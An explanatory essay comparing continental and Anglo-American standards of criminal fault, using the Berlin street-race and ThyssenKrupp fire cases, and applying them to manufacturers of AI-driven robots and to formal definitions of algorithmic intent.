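# Civil-law and common-law standards of fault, and what they mean for AI rules

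## How continental and Anglo-American law grade fault

A fault standard, or culpability standard, is the state of mind or degree of carelessness that the law requires for blame or punishment. Legal systems grade fault because someone who kills on purpose seems to deserve worse than someone who kills through inattention. Two grading schemes are widely used. One comes from continental Europe, where the law rests on comprehensive codes, and German judges and scholars have developed it in the most detail. The other comes from England and spread to the United States and other common-law countries, where judges made much of the law case by case. Lawyers call the continental tradition "civil law", but that term also means the law of private claims for compensation, so "continental" is less ambiguous.

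The two schemes largely agree on how to treat someone who wants to cause harm and someone who never thought of it. They differ over someone who knows of a risk and goes ahead anyway, without wanting the harm. Companies that build or use AI systems are often in that position, because they know from testing roughly how often the system will go wrong.

Suppose a company makes a warehouse robot that, in tests, sometimes failed to recognise a crouching person and struck them. The managers read the results, think the failure rate is low, and put the robot on the market, though they want nobody hurt. Months later it breaks a worker's arm. In much of the United States, a prosecutor would ask whether the managers consciously took a substantial and unjustifiable risk. If they did, they were reckless, whether they accepted that someone might be injured or hoped that nobody would be. A German prosecutor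 would have to determine which attitude they held, because they caused bodily harm with intent if they accepted that the robot might injure a worker, but by negligence if they trusted that it would not.

### The continental grades

Continental lawyers divide intent, which they call *dolus*, into a cognitive element (what the actor knew or foresaw) and a volitional element (the actor's attitude to the foreseen result).

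In *dolus directus of the first degree*, the actor aims at the result. Probability hardly matters. A poor marksman who fires at a distant enemy intends the death even if he is unlikely to hit. *Dolus Eventualis and the Rome Statute Without It?* (Badar, 2009), which compares intent across several legal systems, gives the German name as *Absicht* and equates it with "purpose" in American law.

*Dolus directus of the second degree* covers an actor who does not aim at the result but knows that it is practically certain to follow. Badar gives the example of a soldier who sets out to destroy a building and knows that civilians are inside. Under this standard, he intends their deaths even if he wishes them no harm.

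*Dolus eventualis* is the lowest form of intent, in which the actor sees the result as possible and accepts it. Under article 12 of the *Swiss Criminal Code* (1937), in droit-bilingue.ch's English version, it is enough that a person regards the offence "as being possible and accepts this". Acceptance is weaker than approval. It covers a perpetrator who hopes the harm will not happen but would rather see it happen than give up the plan, a case described by the Egyptian jurist Mohamed Mohie el-Din Awad, whom Badar quotes.

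In *conscious negligence*, the actor sees the same risk but trusts that the harm will not happen. Badar reports that Germany's Federal Court of Justice treats this trust as the boundary between conscious negligence and more serious fault. In *unconscious negligence*, the actor does not see the risk, although a careful person would have. The Swiss definition of negligence covers both kinds, because it includes a person who carelessly fails to consider the consequences and one who carelessly disregards them.

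Two people can know exactly the same thing about a risk, yet continental law may treat one as having acted intentionally and the other as merely negligent. The classification depends on whether the person inwardly accepted the risk, which is a persistent problem for courts because it is hard to prove.

### The Anglo-American grades

The Model Penal Code states the American grades of fault most clearly. It is a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and professors, completed in 1962, and it has no force until a state enacts it. According to *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022), a law review article mainly about section 2.02 of the Code, the Code has influenced American criminal law most through its rules on culpability.

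Under that section, which UMKC School of Law's *Model Penal Code* reprints, a person can be at fault for a result in four ways:

- **Purposely:** it is the person's conscious object to cause the result.
- **Knowingly:** the person is aware that the result is practically certain.
- **Recklessly:** the person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" of the result, and doing so is a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave in that situation.
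- **Negligently:** the person should be aware of such a risk, and failing to perceive it is a gross deviation from reasonable care.

Proof of a higher grade of fault also proves the lower ones, so proof of purpose also proves knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Knowledge is easier to prove for existing facts than for future results. A person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe otherwise. A manager who thinks it highly probable that the robot's camera is defective therefore knows of the defect, but does not, on that basis alone, know in the Code's sense that the robot will injure someone.

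England has no criminal code of this kind, and its definitions come largely from judgments. English lawyers speak of direct intent when the actor aims at a result, and of oblique intent when the actor does not aim at it but knows it is virtually certain. The leading case on oblique intent is the House of Lords' *R v. Woollin* (1998). In a fit of anger, Woollin had thrown his baby son, who was three months old, against something hard, and the child died of a fractured skull. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to cause serious injury. The trial judge told the jury that they could still find intent if Woollin had realised there was a "substantial risk" of it, and they convicted him of murder. The Lords quashed the conviction and substituted manslaughter. Lord Steyn reasoned that a result foreseen as virtually certain is intended, but that the phrase "substantial risk" blurs the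 line between intention and recklessness, and so between murder and manslaughter. LCCSA's *EWCA Crim 1391* (2004), a solicitors' association's note of a later appeal, sets out the test's two requirements, that death or serious injury was virtually certain and that the defendant appreciated this.

English judges once defined intent more broadly. In *Hyam*, decided in the 1970s, a woman set fire to a rival's house and killed the children inside. The jury had to decide whether she knew that death or serious injury was highly probable. The Lords upheld her murder conviction by three to two, though the majority disagreed about how much foresight was needed. Later cases raised the threshold. Lord Steyn conceded in *Woollin* that a terrorist might therefore escape a murder conviction if his bomb killed a disposal expert, since he may not have foreseen that death as virtually certain. Lord Steyn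 thought this tolerable because manslaughter can also bring a life sentence. A German court could convict the same bomber of an intentional killing if it found that he had accepted the death.

The leading English case on recklessness is *R v G* (2003). Two boys, aged 11 and 12, lit some newspapers behind a shop and left them, expecting the fire to burn itself out. It spread to the building and did about £1 million of damage. Under the earlier *Caldwell* test, a person could be reckless by giving no thought to a risk that would have been obvious to a reasonable adult. The House of Lords abandoned that test. In the words of Law Gazette's *Disclosure of information by prosecution*, a set of case reports, it was "neither moral nor just" to convict a person based on what someone else would have apprehended. A person is now reckless about a result only if they are aware of a risk that it will occur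 and taking that risk is unreasonable in the circumstances known to them.

The English definition omits the American word "substantial". In *Two Models of Criminal Fault*, the legal philosopher Duff (2019) reports an argument by Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan that the word adds nothing to "unjustifiable". Duff disagrees, arguing that some unjustified risks are too slight for criminal law to bother with. Whether the definition includes the word could decide a case about a product that fails very rarely.

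### Where the two schemes part

The table sets the grades side by side, with German law standing for the continental scheme.

| The actor's state of mind | Continental grade | Model Penal Code | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims at the result | Dolus directus, first degree (intent) | Purpose | Direct intent |
| Does not aim at it, but knows it is practically certain | Dolus directus, second degree (intent) | Knowledge | Oblique intent |
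| Sees it as possible and accepts it | Dolus eventualis (intent) | Recklessness, if the risk is substantial and unjustifiable | Recklessness, if the risk is unreasonable |
| Sees it as possible but trusts it will not happen | Conscious negligence (negligence) | Recklessness, on the same condition | Recklessness, on the same condition |
| Does not see the risk, but should | Unconscious negligence (negligence) | Negligence, if the failure is a gross deviation | Negligence |

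Recklessness covers both dolus eventualis and conscious negligence, which continental law separates into intent and negligence. A pre-trial chamber of the International Criminal Court also distinguished recklessness from dolus eventualis in 2007, in the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga. As Badar recounts, the judges held that a reckless person need only be aware of the risk, whereas dolus eventualis also requires the person to be reconciled to the result. They counted dolus eventualis, but not recklessness, as intent under the court's statute. Later chambers rejected the inclusion of dolus eventualis.

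The categories in the two schemes do not match exactly. A continental court can find intent when someone accepts a fairly small risk, which an American court might not consider substantial. In either scheme, a manager who considers a danger and honestly concludes that there is none is at most negligent, because the manager is no longer aware of a risk.

Both systems have trouble classifying conscious risk-takers. German law has no category between intent and negligence, so courts must assign each of them to one or the other based on an attitude that nobody can observe. Theorists developed dolus eventualis in the nineteenth century to catch offenders whom a strict notion of intent would have let go. Common-law courts can keep intent narrow because they have recklessness as a lesser category, but that category covers very different people. Duff contrasts someone who does not care whether the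 harm happens with someone who thinks it unlikely and hopes to avoid it. English law treats both as reckless. Duff would separate them, and he suggests that "advertent negligence" may be a better name for the second person's fault.

Duff also doubts that awareness of a risk should be so central to the common-law scheme, since failing to notice a danger can itself show how little a person cares about others. *Awareness and the recklessness/negligence distinction* (2023) replies that awareness does mark a moral difference. The dispute matters for product testing because a company that never tests its robot may never become aware of the risk. On the standard account, that company is negligent, while a more diligent competitor might be reckless.

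### What turns on the line

Section 15 of Germany's *Criminal Code* (1998) limits criminal liability to intentional conduct unless a provision expressly extends it to negligence. The Model Penal Code sets a lower default, under which recklessness is enough if a statute does not specify the required fault. Where a statute does not specify fault, someone who knowingly takes a serious and unjustified risk, trusting that all will go well, is therefore guilty under the Model Penal Code's default but not under Germany's.

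For example, Duff points out that the German offence of damaging property requires intent, while England's Criminal Damage Act 1971 covers both intentional and reckless damage. If the robot crushes a parked car and the managers had trusted that it would not, they have committed no offence of criminal damage in Germany, but they may have in England.

The gap between intent and negligence is narrower where people are hurt, because German law does punish negligent killing and negligent bodily harm, but the penalties still differ a great deal. Under the German *Criminal Code*, an intentional killing normally brings at least five years in prison, or life if specific aggravating circumstances make it murder. A negligent killing brings at most five years, or only a fine. The maximum for simple bodily harm is five years if intentional and three if negligent. If the managers accepted that a worker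 might be injured and the worker dies of the injury, negligence about the death is enough for a sentence that normally starts at three years.

The distinction between accepting a risk and trusting that no harm will follow matters most when no harm results. An attempt requires intent, and in Germany dolus eventualis is enough. Duff cites a 1988 case about a man who knew that he was HIV-positive and had unprotected sex without warning his partners. Nobody could prove that he had infected anyone, so the question was whether he had attempted to cause bodily harm. The court required proof both that he knew of the risk and that he accepted it. If he had merely trusted that no infection would follow, he would not have been guilty of an attempt. On the same logic, managers could in principle be charged with attempted killing after a near miss if they accepted that a robot might kill someone, but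 not if they trusted that it was safe. In English law, recklessness about the harm is not enough for an attempt to cause it.

### Criminal, administrative and civil liability

These standards apply to criminal liability, where a conviction can lead to prison. Even there, some offences carry strict liability, which does not depend on intent or negligence. Section 2.05 of the Model Penal Code limits strict liability to minor offences called violations and to offences in other statutes whose legislators plainly meant to impose liability without fault.

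Administrative liability usually means a fine from a regulator, and it generally requires less fault. German law has a separate class of regulatory violations, the *Ordnungswidrigkeiten*, which are formally not crimes. Duff notes that negligence is typically enough for these violations. When it is, the line between dolus eventualis and conscious negligence does not determine liability, though it can still affect the size of the fine.

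Civil liability aims to compensate, so an injured worker who sues a robot's maker does not ordinarily have to prove anyone's state of mind. Failure to take reasonable care is enough, and strict liability does not require even that. State of mind still matters in some cases. American courts may add punitive damages, which are meant to punish, when the defendant was malicious or reckless. Some rules depend on gross negligence, a serious departure from reasonable care, and legal systems disagree about whether it requires awareness of the risk. Criminal law also uses the term. In England, a grossly negligent breach of duty that causes death can be manslaughter.

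Under all three headings the defendant is a person or a company. The Model Penal Code defines "person" as a natural person and, where relevant, a corporation or unincorporated association, which excludes machines. A court therefore has to decide what the engineer who read the test results knew and what the manager who approved the release concluded from them, not whether the robot accepted the worker's injury. In a large company, the engineer and the manager may be different people. German criminal law convicts only human beings, and companies pay regulatory fines instead. Where an offence depends on a special status that only the company has, section 14 of the German *Criminal Code* can treat the company's representatives as having that status too, which prevents managers from escaping liability because they lack it.

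### Differences inside each tradition

Neither tradition is uniform. By 1983 more than thirty American states had adopted the Model Penal Code in whole or part, often with changes. Congress never adopted it, and federal statutes still use older terms such as "willfully" and "malice aforethought". The Code allows a murder conviction for a reckless killing that shows extreme indifference to human life, a rule that has no counterpart in *Woollin*. According to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix*, Australian federal law requires awareness of a "substantial" risk for recklessness, which is closer to the American definition than to the English one.

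Of the continental systems, French law departs furthest from the German model. French writers recognise *dol éventuel*, but Badar explains that it cannot support a conviction for *meurtre*, or intentional killing. It can aggravate an unintentional killing or amount to a separate offence of endangering others. A French court would thus treat managers who accepted a death as having killed unintentionally, while a German court would find intent. Dutch law is closer to German law. It recognises conditional intent (*voorwaardelijk opzet*), and Dutch courts ask whether the actor knowingly accepted a considerable chance of the result, so the size of the risk is part of the definition.

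Italy's code treats an offender as acting intentionally only if he both foresaw and willed the result. According to Badar, a defendant can will a result without desiring it, and even a small risk is enough if he accepted the harm in order to get what he wanted.

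## Two courts on risks knowingly run: the Berlin street race and the ThyssenKrupp fire

Courts rarely have a confession to show whether someone accepted a death or trusted that it would not happen, so they have to infer the attitude from what the person knew, did and wanted. German judges did this between 2017 and 2022 for a fatal street race in Berlin, and Italian judges did it for a fire at a Turin steelworks. The German courts convicted the Berlin driver of murder, while the Italian courts convicted the Turin chief executive only of negligent killing, although he had known of the danger for far longer.

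### The Berlin race

At about half past midnight on 1 February 2016, two men whom the judgments call H. and N. stopped side by side at a red light on the Kurfürstendamm, a main shopping street. They raced twice to the next red light, and N., who had the more powerful car, won both times. They then raced on for about 1.6 kilometres. H. came out of a bend behind N. and saw a red light about 250 metres ahead, at a junction where buildings hid the traffic coming from the right. He pressed the accelerator to the floor, entered the junction at 160 to 170 km/h in a 50 km/h zone, and hit a car crossing on green. Its driver died at the scene.

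The Berlin Regional Court, in LG Berlin (2017), convicted both men of murder and sentenced them to life in prison. No German court had convicted street racers of murder before. Dova (2015) had written that the Federal Court of Justice (BGH) tended to keep intent to kill within narrow limits. Scholars disagreed about the verdict. Momsen (2018), in *Die Diskussion um die sog. Raser-Fälle*, called it symbolic criminal law, in which a court uses an especially severe sentence in a single case to send the public a message.

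The BGH quashed both convictions on 1 March 2018. The judges objected first to the timing of the intent (BGH 2018). The trial court had found that the men accepted a death "at the latest" when they entered the junction, but also that H. could no longer react by then. Intent must exist while the person is still doing something that causes the death, or could still prevent it. If H. accepted the death only when the crash had become unavoidable, his acceptance had no legal significance.

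The BGH also rejected the trial court's treatment of the danger to the drivers themselves. A driver who realises that a crash could injure him too may well trust that there will be no crash, so a court has to consider that danger. The trial judges had dismissed it on the theory that people in powerful cars feel as safe as in a tank or a castle. The BGH held that no such rule of experience exists, and that courts may not presume intent, or its absence, for "racers" as a group. The trial judges had also contradicted themselves by finding that the men felt safe in their cars but had accepted that N.'s passenger might be fatally injured in one of them.

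On the same day as the Berlin ruling, the BGH upheld a Bremen motorcyclist's conviction for negligent killing (*Fahrlässige Tötung im Straßenverkehr*, 2018). According to Safferling's *Der Motorrad Raser* (2018), he had ridden at up to 150 km/h near a junction where the limit was 50 and had killed a pedestrian who crossed against the light. In the Berlin ruling, the BGH noted that how much danger a driver thinks he is in may depend on whether he is in a car or on a motorcycle.

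A different chamber of the Regional Court retried the Berlin case and, on 26 March 2019, again convicted both men of murder. It found that H. made his decision as he left the bend, when he could still have braked. On 18 June 2020 the BGH upheld H.'s conviction. BGH (2020) applied the usual distinction between accepting that someone may die and trusting that no one will. Under the court's settled case law, intent requires that the person saw death as a not entirely remote consequence, and trust rules out intent only if it is serious and not just vague.

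H.'s knowledge was fairly easy to prove. He knew the area, saw the red light, and knew there was still traffic. He had also told a traffic psychologist that he avoided this risk by day but took it at night.

The trial judges inferred his acceptance mainly from the extraordinary danger of his driving, and then considered three facts that might point the other way:

- **His own danger.** H. pictured the front of his modern car hitting the weaker side of another car, and expected only minor injuries to himself. He had not reckoned with a lorry. The BGH held that when the accident a driver pictured is the one that happens, only the danger to himself in that accident counts.
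- **His goal.** The defence argued that H. could not have accepted a crash, because a crash would lose him the race. The BGH answered that he had raised the risk to the maximum for a chance of winning, so the trial judges could conclude that he was ultimately indifferent to the other consequences. In BGH (2021), the judges reasoned similarly that a driver's strong will to escape the police can be decisive evidence of acceptance.
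- **His overconfidence.** H. thought himself a superior driver. The BGH criticised the trial judges for dismissing this belief merely because it was not a serious mental disorder. But the mistake did not affect the result. H. knew that he would be unable to react to crossing traffic, so his supposed skill gave him no basis for trust.

The BGH quashed N.'s conviction again and ordered another trial, because agreeing to race did not mean agreeing to kill. Appeal judges in Germany check a trial court's assessment of the evidence for legal errors, and must accept it even if another assessment would have been more plausible. The 2020 decision on H. therefore allows courts to infer acceptance from such facts but does not require them to.

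H. then complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that the judges had inferred his intent from the danger of his driving, which he said was obvious only in hindsight. On 7 December 2022, the court declined to take up his complaint (BVerfG, 2022). It conceded that the line between dolus eventualis and conscious negligence is blurred at the edges, but found the case law clear enough to satisfy the constitution. It said that danger was an important indicator of intent, and that the trial judges had also examined H.'s personality, his motives and his opinion of his own driving.

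### The Turin fire

Piva's *“Tesi” e “antitesi” sul dolo eventuale nel caso ThyssenKrupp* dates the fire at ThyssenKrupp's Turin works to 6 December 2007. Shortly after midnight, a steel strip rubbed against the machinery and threw off sparks, which set fire to paper and oil on the floor. The flames burst a rubber hose containing high-pressure hydraulic oil, and the spray exploded into a burning cloud that engulfed workers who had approached with short-range extinguishers. Seven of them died.

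In *Cassazione Penale, Sezioni Unite, 18 settembre 2014 n. 38343* (2014), the Corte di Cassazione, Italy's highest criminal court, describes a plant in decline. The company was closing it and moving the equipment elsewhere. The hydrants lacked pressure, the control room's telephone was broken, and after the fire inspectors counted 116 irregularities.

Managers had received warnings. In June 2006 a fire destroyed another of the group's plants, causing hundreds of millions of euros in damage. The group then made fire prevention a priority and set aside extra money for it. Its insurer's engineers recommended an automatic detection and extinguishing system for the line that later burned. Harald Espenhahn, the Italian company's chief executive, who was also responsible for workplace safety, postponed the investment, first to a later financial year and then until after the line had moved.

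Prosecutors charged Espenhahn with intentional killing and five other managers with negligent killing. The Turin trial court convicted all six as charged. On 28 February 2013 the appeal court reduced Espenhahn's offence to negligent killing, aggravated because he had foreseen the result. According to *Dolo eventuale (quadro sinottico)*, an Italian overview of the doctrine, both courts relied on a test proposed by the German jurist Frank, though they reached opposite results on Espenhahn. The test asks whether the person would still have acted if he had been certain of the harm.

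Prosecutors appealed to the Court of Cassation. Its Joint Sections, which resolve disagreements between the court's chambers, had to find the "exact boundary" between dolus eventualis and conscious negligence (Aimi 2014, *Il dilemma del dolo eventuale*). The prosecutors argued that accepting the risk was enough for dolus eventualis. They said Espenhahn might have hoped for luck but had no reasonable ground for confidence, because the most skilled staff had left and the emergency plan sent workers to fight fires instead of evacuating them.

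The Joint Sections rejected this argument on 24 April 2014 and published their reasons that September. In their view, knowing of a danger and carelessly failing to control it is typical negligence. Because Italy's penal code ties intent to the result, a court must find that the person clearly pictured the specific harm, weighed that possible harm against his goal, and decided to go ahead anyway. The judges warned that if accepting a risk were enough for intent, crimes of causing harm would become crimes of creating danger.

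They did not think Espenhahn had made such a decision. The group was campaigning hard against fire, and nothing suggested that a senior manager had knowingly defied that policy and accepted another disaster. The director had the plant cleaned up before Espenhahn's visits, which gave Espenhahn a false picture of its condition. Espenhahn also made the grave mistake of believing that workers could continue to control the small fires that kept breaking out.

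These reasons are open to challenge. The group's campaign also made money available for fire protection, and Espenhahn put off spending it. If a cleaned-up plant counts in a chief executive's favour, a company that keeps bad news from its leaders also makes it harder to prove that they acted with intent. Cappellini (2015), among others, criticised how the court resolved the case.

A separate charge under Article 437 of the penal code was easier to prove. The article punishes the intentional failure to install workplace safety equipment, so prosecutors did not have to prove that a manager accepted a death. Germany took a comparable step in 2017 when it made illegal racing an offence in itself, and Italy created an offence of omitting AI safety measures in 2026. The trial court also fined ThyssenKrupp's Italian company €1 million, confiscated €800,000, and barred the company from public subsidies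 and from advertising for six months. The appeal court upheld these penalties.

### The indicators of acceptance

The Joint Sections listed the kinds of evidence from which a court can reconstruct a decision:

- the conduct itself, such as the choice of weapon and the number of blows in a violent crime
- how far the conduct departed from the required standard of care
- the person's character, history and experience
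- how long the conduct lasted and whether the person repeated it, since long deliberation suggests acceptance and a sudden impulse suggests carelessness
- what the person did afterwards, such as helping the victims or fleeing
- the person's goal, and whether the harm makes sense as a price for reaching it
- how probable the harm was, as the person perceived it
- what the person stood to suffer if the harm occurred
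- whether the underlying activity was lawful, since a lawful setting makes an honest mistake more plausible
- how the person came to feel confident, although hope or optimism alone settles little
- the answer to Frank's question

The list is open-ended, and the same indicator can point either way. The court recalled a woman who infected her partner with HIV after a previous partner had died in similar circumstances. Her experience suggested that she fully understood what could happen and accepted it. A knife-thrower's experience suggests that he does not accept hitting his assistant, because long practice gives him reason to believe he will miss. If the evidence leaves a reasonable doubt, the court must choose negligence.

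Italian courts have since adopted the method, though Cappellini found the first rulings laborious. Spina (2019) describes a later trial court that used five of the indicators and seemed to add Frank's question as a sixth.

### Why a manufacturer resembles the steelworks

A company that ships a product with a known defect rate is closer to Espenhahn's position than to H.'s. Its business is lawful. Several people make the decision over weeks or months, using reports that may be incomplete, and they usually have a financial reason not to delay. They can still repair or withdraw the product after the decision, so the problem that got the first Berlin verdict overturned seldom arises. They are also unlikely to be near the product when it fails, so their lack of fear for themselves is little evidence of what they accepted.

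The Turin indicators would point both ways for such a company. Long deliberation with full test results suggests that it accepted the harm. A lawful business, serious attempts to fix the defect and the prospect of ruinous publicity suggest that it trusted the harm would not occur. Internal documents could be decisive. If they showed that managers had compared the cost of a repair with the compensation they expected to pay injured customers, a court would have strong evidence that the managers accepted injuries as a business expense.

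The Joint Sections remarked that judges can almost never measure how probable the harm was and must estimate it roughly. A manufacturer, however, may have measured it. Espenhahn could believe that workers would control the next fire, since they had controlled earlier ones, but a manager whose tests show a steady rate of dangerous failures has less reason to believe that harm will be avoided.

### Rival theories of dolus eventualis

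German and Italian lawyers have long disagreed about what separates dolus eventualis from conscious negligence. The disagreement affects which facts a prosecutor must prove.

On the *probability theory*, a person intends a harm if he thought it sufficiently likely, so the court does not have to examine his inner attitude. The main objections are that nobody can say where the threshold lies, and that a person may run a high risk while sincerely trying to avoid the harm. Supporters can reply that someone who knowingly creates an extreme danger has no serious basis for trusting in luck. H. accused the German courts of using a version of this theory, under which a person acts with intent if he runs a risk that a rational person would run only if he wanted the harm. He objected that under such a test the court judges an imaginary rational person instead of the defendant. The Constitutional Court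 answered that the judges had not used this test, and did not defend it.

The *consent theory* requires the person to approve the harm or at least reconcile himself to it. Both the BGH and the Joint Sections take this view in some form. Critics say it stretches the word "approve" to cover a death the person did not want, and that judges end up attributing approval to anyone whose conduct was dangerous enough. The Constitutional Court replied that someone who takes a risk to reach a goal can accept, in the legal sense, a bad outcome that defeats the goal.

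The Turin prosecutors objected that the consent theory was too narrow. They argued that a life is worth so much more than the money saved on safety that hardly any manager would accept a death in exchange, so courts would never find intent in workplace cases. The Joint Sections accepted a narrow category because intent carries much heavier penalties than negligence, and they wanted dolus eventualis to have tight and predictable limits.

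Under a third theory, fault depends on whether the person *took the risk seriously*. Someone who did and went ahead anyway acted with intent, while someone who persuaded himself that nothing would happen was negligent. Italian courts have often put this in terms of doubt, so that a person who acts without resolving it accepts the harm. The Joint Sections objected that few people reason so neatly. The theory fits the knife-thrower, who considers the danger and rules it out, but careless people often leave a doubt unresolved without deciding anything. It also seems to favour people who are good at deceiving themselves. Its defenders can answer that doubt is still useful evidence, which the Joint Sections accepted, and that the German requirement of serious trust limits the benefit of self-deception, as in the case of H., whose belief in his driving skill did not help him.

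*Frank's formula* narrows dolus eventualis further, because it covers only people who would have acted even if they had been certain of the harm. The prosecutors objected that this replaces what the defendant did with what he might have done, and in effect requires proof that he was ready to act with direct intent. The Joint Sections replied that criminal courts often make hypothetical judgments, and that this one is sound when there is reliable evidence about the person. Sometimes there is none, and even the defendant could not say what he would have done. The Joint Sections therefore treated the formula as the most important indicator, virtually decisive when the answer is clear, but not as the only test.

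Frank's formula fits the Berlin verdict poorly. If H. had been certain of a crash, he would have known he could not win and would presumably have braked. Under the formula, that points to negligence, yet the BGH upheld his conviction for murder. Most manufacturers would also easily avoid a finding of intent, since few would release a product if they were certain it would kill someone.

### The same facts in American and English law

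Under the Model Penal Code, a reckless killing is manslaughter, and H. was reckless when he knowingly drove blind through a red light at more than three times the speed limit. Prosecutors would not need to prove that he had accepted anyone's death. A jury could well find that he also showed extreme indifference to human life, which would make the killing murder. It would judge how extreme his indifference was from much of the same evidence used in Berlin, including the speed, the hidden side street and the trivial motive. N. was probably reckless too, but prosecutors would also have to show that his part in the race caused the death, even though the fatal collision was with H.'s car.

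Espenhahn would probably be guilty of manslaughter under the Code if he was aware of a substantial risk that workers would die. The Italian finding of conscious negligence does not quite prove that he was aware, because the Joint Sections accepted that a negligent person's foresight may be vague. If a jury believed he thought workers could control any fire, it might find that he was unaware of the risk of death. His offence would then be negligent homicide if his failure to see the risk was gross enough. Extreme-indifference murder would be hard to prove for the reasons that persuaded the Joint Sections, especially his belief that the fires were manageable.

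In England, neither man would be guilty of murder on these facts. Death or serious injury was not virtually certain when H. accelerated or when Espenhahn postponed the investment, and English law does not treat extreme indifference as enough for murder. H. could be charged with manslaughter or with causing death by dangerous driving. The second offence depends on how badly he drove, not on whether he accepted the risk of killing someone.

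For Espenhahn, the natural charge would be gross negligence manslaughter. Prosecutors would have to prove that he owed the workers a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused their deaths, and that a reasonable person in his position would have foreseen a serious and obvious risk of death. The jury would also have to consider the breach bad enough to be criminal. Prosecutors would not have to prove that he foresaw the risk himself, though his foresight would be relevant to how bad the breach was. If the fire happened today, they could also charge the company under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, if the way its senior managers organised its activities was a substantial element of a gross breach.

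## Applying both schemes to a machine that estimates probabilities

The judges in Berlin and Turin had to work out what a man had foreseen and what he thought about it. Some computer programs store comparable information as numbers. A program that chooses between actions by comparing their expected benefits may store one number for the probability of an accident and another for how heavily an accident counts against acting. A court cannot convict the program, but the numbers can be evidence of what its makers knew and chose. They can also be used to test the law, by checking which answer each scheme gives when nobody has to guess at the state of mind.

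### Definitions of intent for algorithms

In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, Ashton (2021) used English and American criminal law to write tests of intent that a programmer or a court could apply to software. Earlier definitions had mostly come from psychology and philosophy. Ashton thought developers would be safer with legal definitions because a court would be more likely to accept those.

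Under the main definition, an algorithm directly intends a result if it meets four conditions:

1. It had a choice of actions.
2. It can observe the result or infer it.
3. By its own estimate, the action could cause the result.
4. It aims at the result. The aim is explicit if the result is something the algorithm is trying to achieve. The aim is implicit if the algorithm had another action that, by its own estimate, was less likely to cause the result.

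The third condition sets no minimum probability, so it covers the poor marksman who fires at a distant enemy. The algorithm's own estimate counts even if it is wrong, so a program that tried to set off a fake bomb would intend the explosion if it estimated that the bomb was real. All four conditions apply at the moment of action. The BGH took the same view of timing when it quashed the first Berlin verdict.

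Implicit aim is the weak point. Ashton defends it with the example of someone who fires a gun at another person's head, since no court would believe that he had no aim to hurt anyone. But read literally, the condition covers much more. Suppose a delivery robot can choose between two streets and takes the faster one, where it estimates a slightly higher chance of hitting someone. It meets all four conditions, so under the definition it directly intends the collision, even though a collision would not help it make the delivery. H. could have braked, so he too would have directly intended the death, which is a higher grade than the German courts found. Ashton notes that a car built to avoid such outcomes might never leave the garage, and that designers would have to balance safety against the car's task. That is useful to a designer but not to a court that has to separate intent from carelessness.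 Explicit aim is closer to what judges mean by purpose.

Ashton adds a rule that if an algorithm directly intends a final result, it also directly intends whatever its actions must bring about on the way. The rule comes from an English case about a man who bribed a mayor. Although his goal was to expose corruption, he still intended to corrupt an official.

To obliquely intend a side effect, the algorithm must directly intend another result. It must also be almost certain that the side effect will follow, either from the action itself or if the action achieves its aim. The second alternative matters when success is unlikely. In an example that Ashton adapts from the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, a man puts a bomb on his own aircraft to collect the insurance. If the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of exploding, the passengers will probably live, so the first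 alternative isn't met. But if the bomb explodes as he wants, they will almost certainly die, so he obliquely intends their deaths under the second.

These definitions correspond roughly to the two forms of dolus directus, and none covers dolus eventualis. Ashton thinks they should broadly carry over to continental law, but leaves a proper comparison to others.

### Intention without side effects

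Another way to define intention is to ask what the agent would have done if the facts had been different. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) does this for an agent that assigns each outcome a probability and a value (its utility) and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. To test whether the agent acted for the sake of some outcome, the paper treats that outcome as certain whatever the agent does, and checks whether another action would then be at least as good as the one it chose. If so, the outcome was part of the agent's reason for acting.

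The insurance bomber case shows the difference from Ashton's approach. Say the payout is worth 100 to him and a shopping trip is worth 1. If the payout were going to arrive anyway, he would go shopping, so he intends the payout. But he would still plant the bomb for the money if the passengers were going to die anyway, so the counterfactual test does not count their deaths as intended. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, works through this case and adds a confidence threshold to cover such deaths. A side effect is obliquely intended when its probability exceeds the threshold, calculated either across all outcomes or only across those in which the plan succeeds. This added test does not use the agent's utilities.

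The two approaches also differ on unlikely outcomes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think it odd to say that someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win the jackpot, and prefer "hopes". Ashton follows the criminal law, which treats a marksman's unlikely hit as intended. The law has good reason for this, because otherwise people could try to kill someone by a method unlikely to succeed without risking a conviction for attempted murder.

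Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also acknowledge that the result can depend on how someone describes the situation. In one version of the trolley problem, a thought experiment about sacrificing one person to save five, the agent diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track where it will hit a man and stop. The agent intends the collision but not the death if the model represents them as separate events, but intends the death if the model combines them into one. A company that designs its own system also chooses the categories the system uses, so a court should be careful about accepting the company's model of what the system intended.

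Their measure of blame is separate from intention. They start with how much an action raised the probability of a bad outcome compared with an alternative, and reduce the figure if the alternative was costly to the agent:

*degree of blame = increase in probability × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N*

N sets how much cost matters. If releasing a robot raises the chance of an injury by 3 percentage points, and delaying the release would have cost 20 when N is 100, the degree of blame is 0.03 × (1 − 20/100), or 0.024. For a drunk driver who thinks he is safe, or a doctor who never read the warnings about a drug, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use the probability the person ought to have had instead of the one they believed. The measure can therefore be used for negligence as well as conscious risk-taking, but a person has to decide which probability to put in.

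### Why recklessness is harder to program

A programmer who wants to stop an algorithm from intending harm can use the algorithm's own aims and estimates. Ashton argues that preventing recklessness is harder because it requires a standard of acceptable risk, which may change, and a ranking of harms by severity, both of which must come from outside the algorithm. The ranking is needed because a 0.5% chance of breaking a window is very different from a 0.5% chance of killing someone. Courts, however, may find recklessness easier to establish than intent, because they need to know less about what the algorithm was aiming at.

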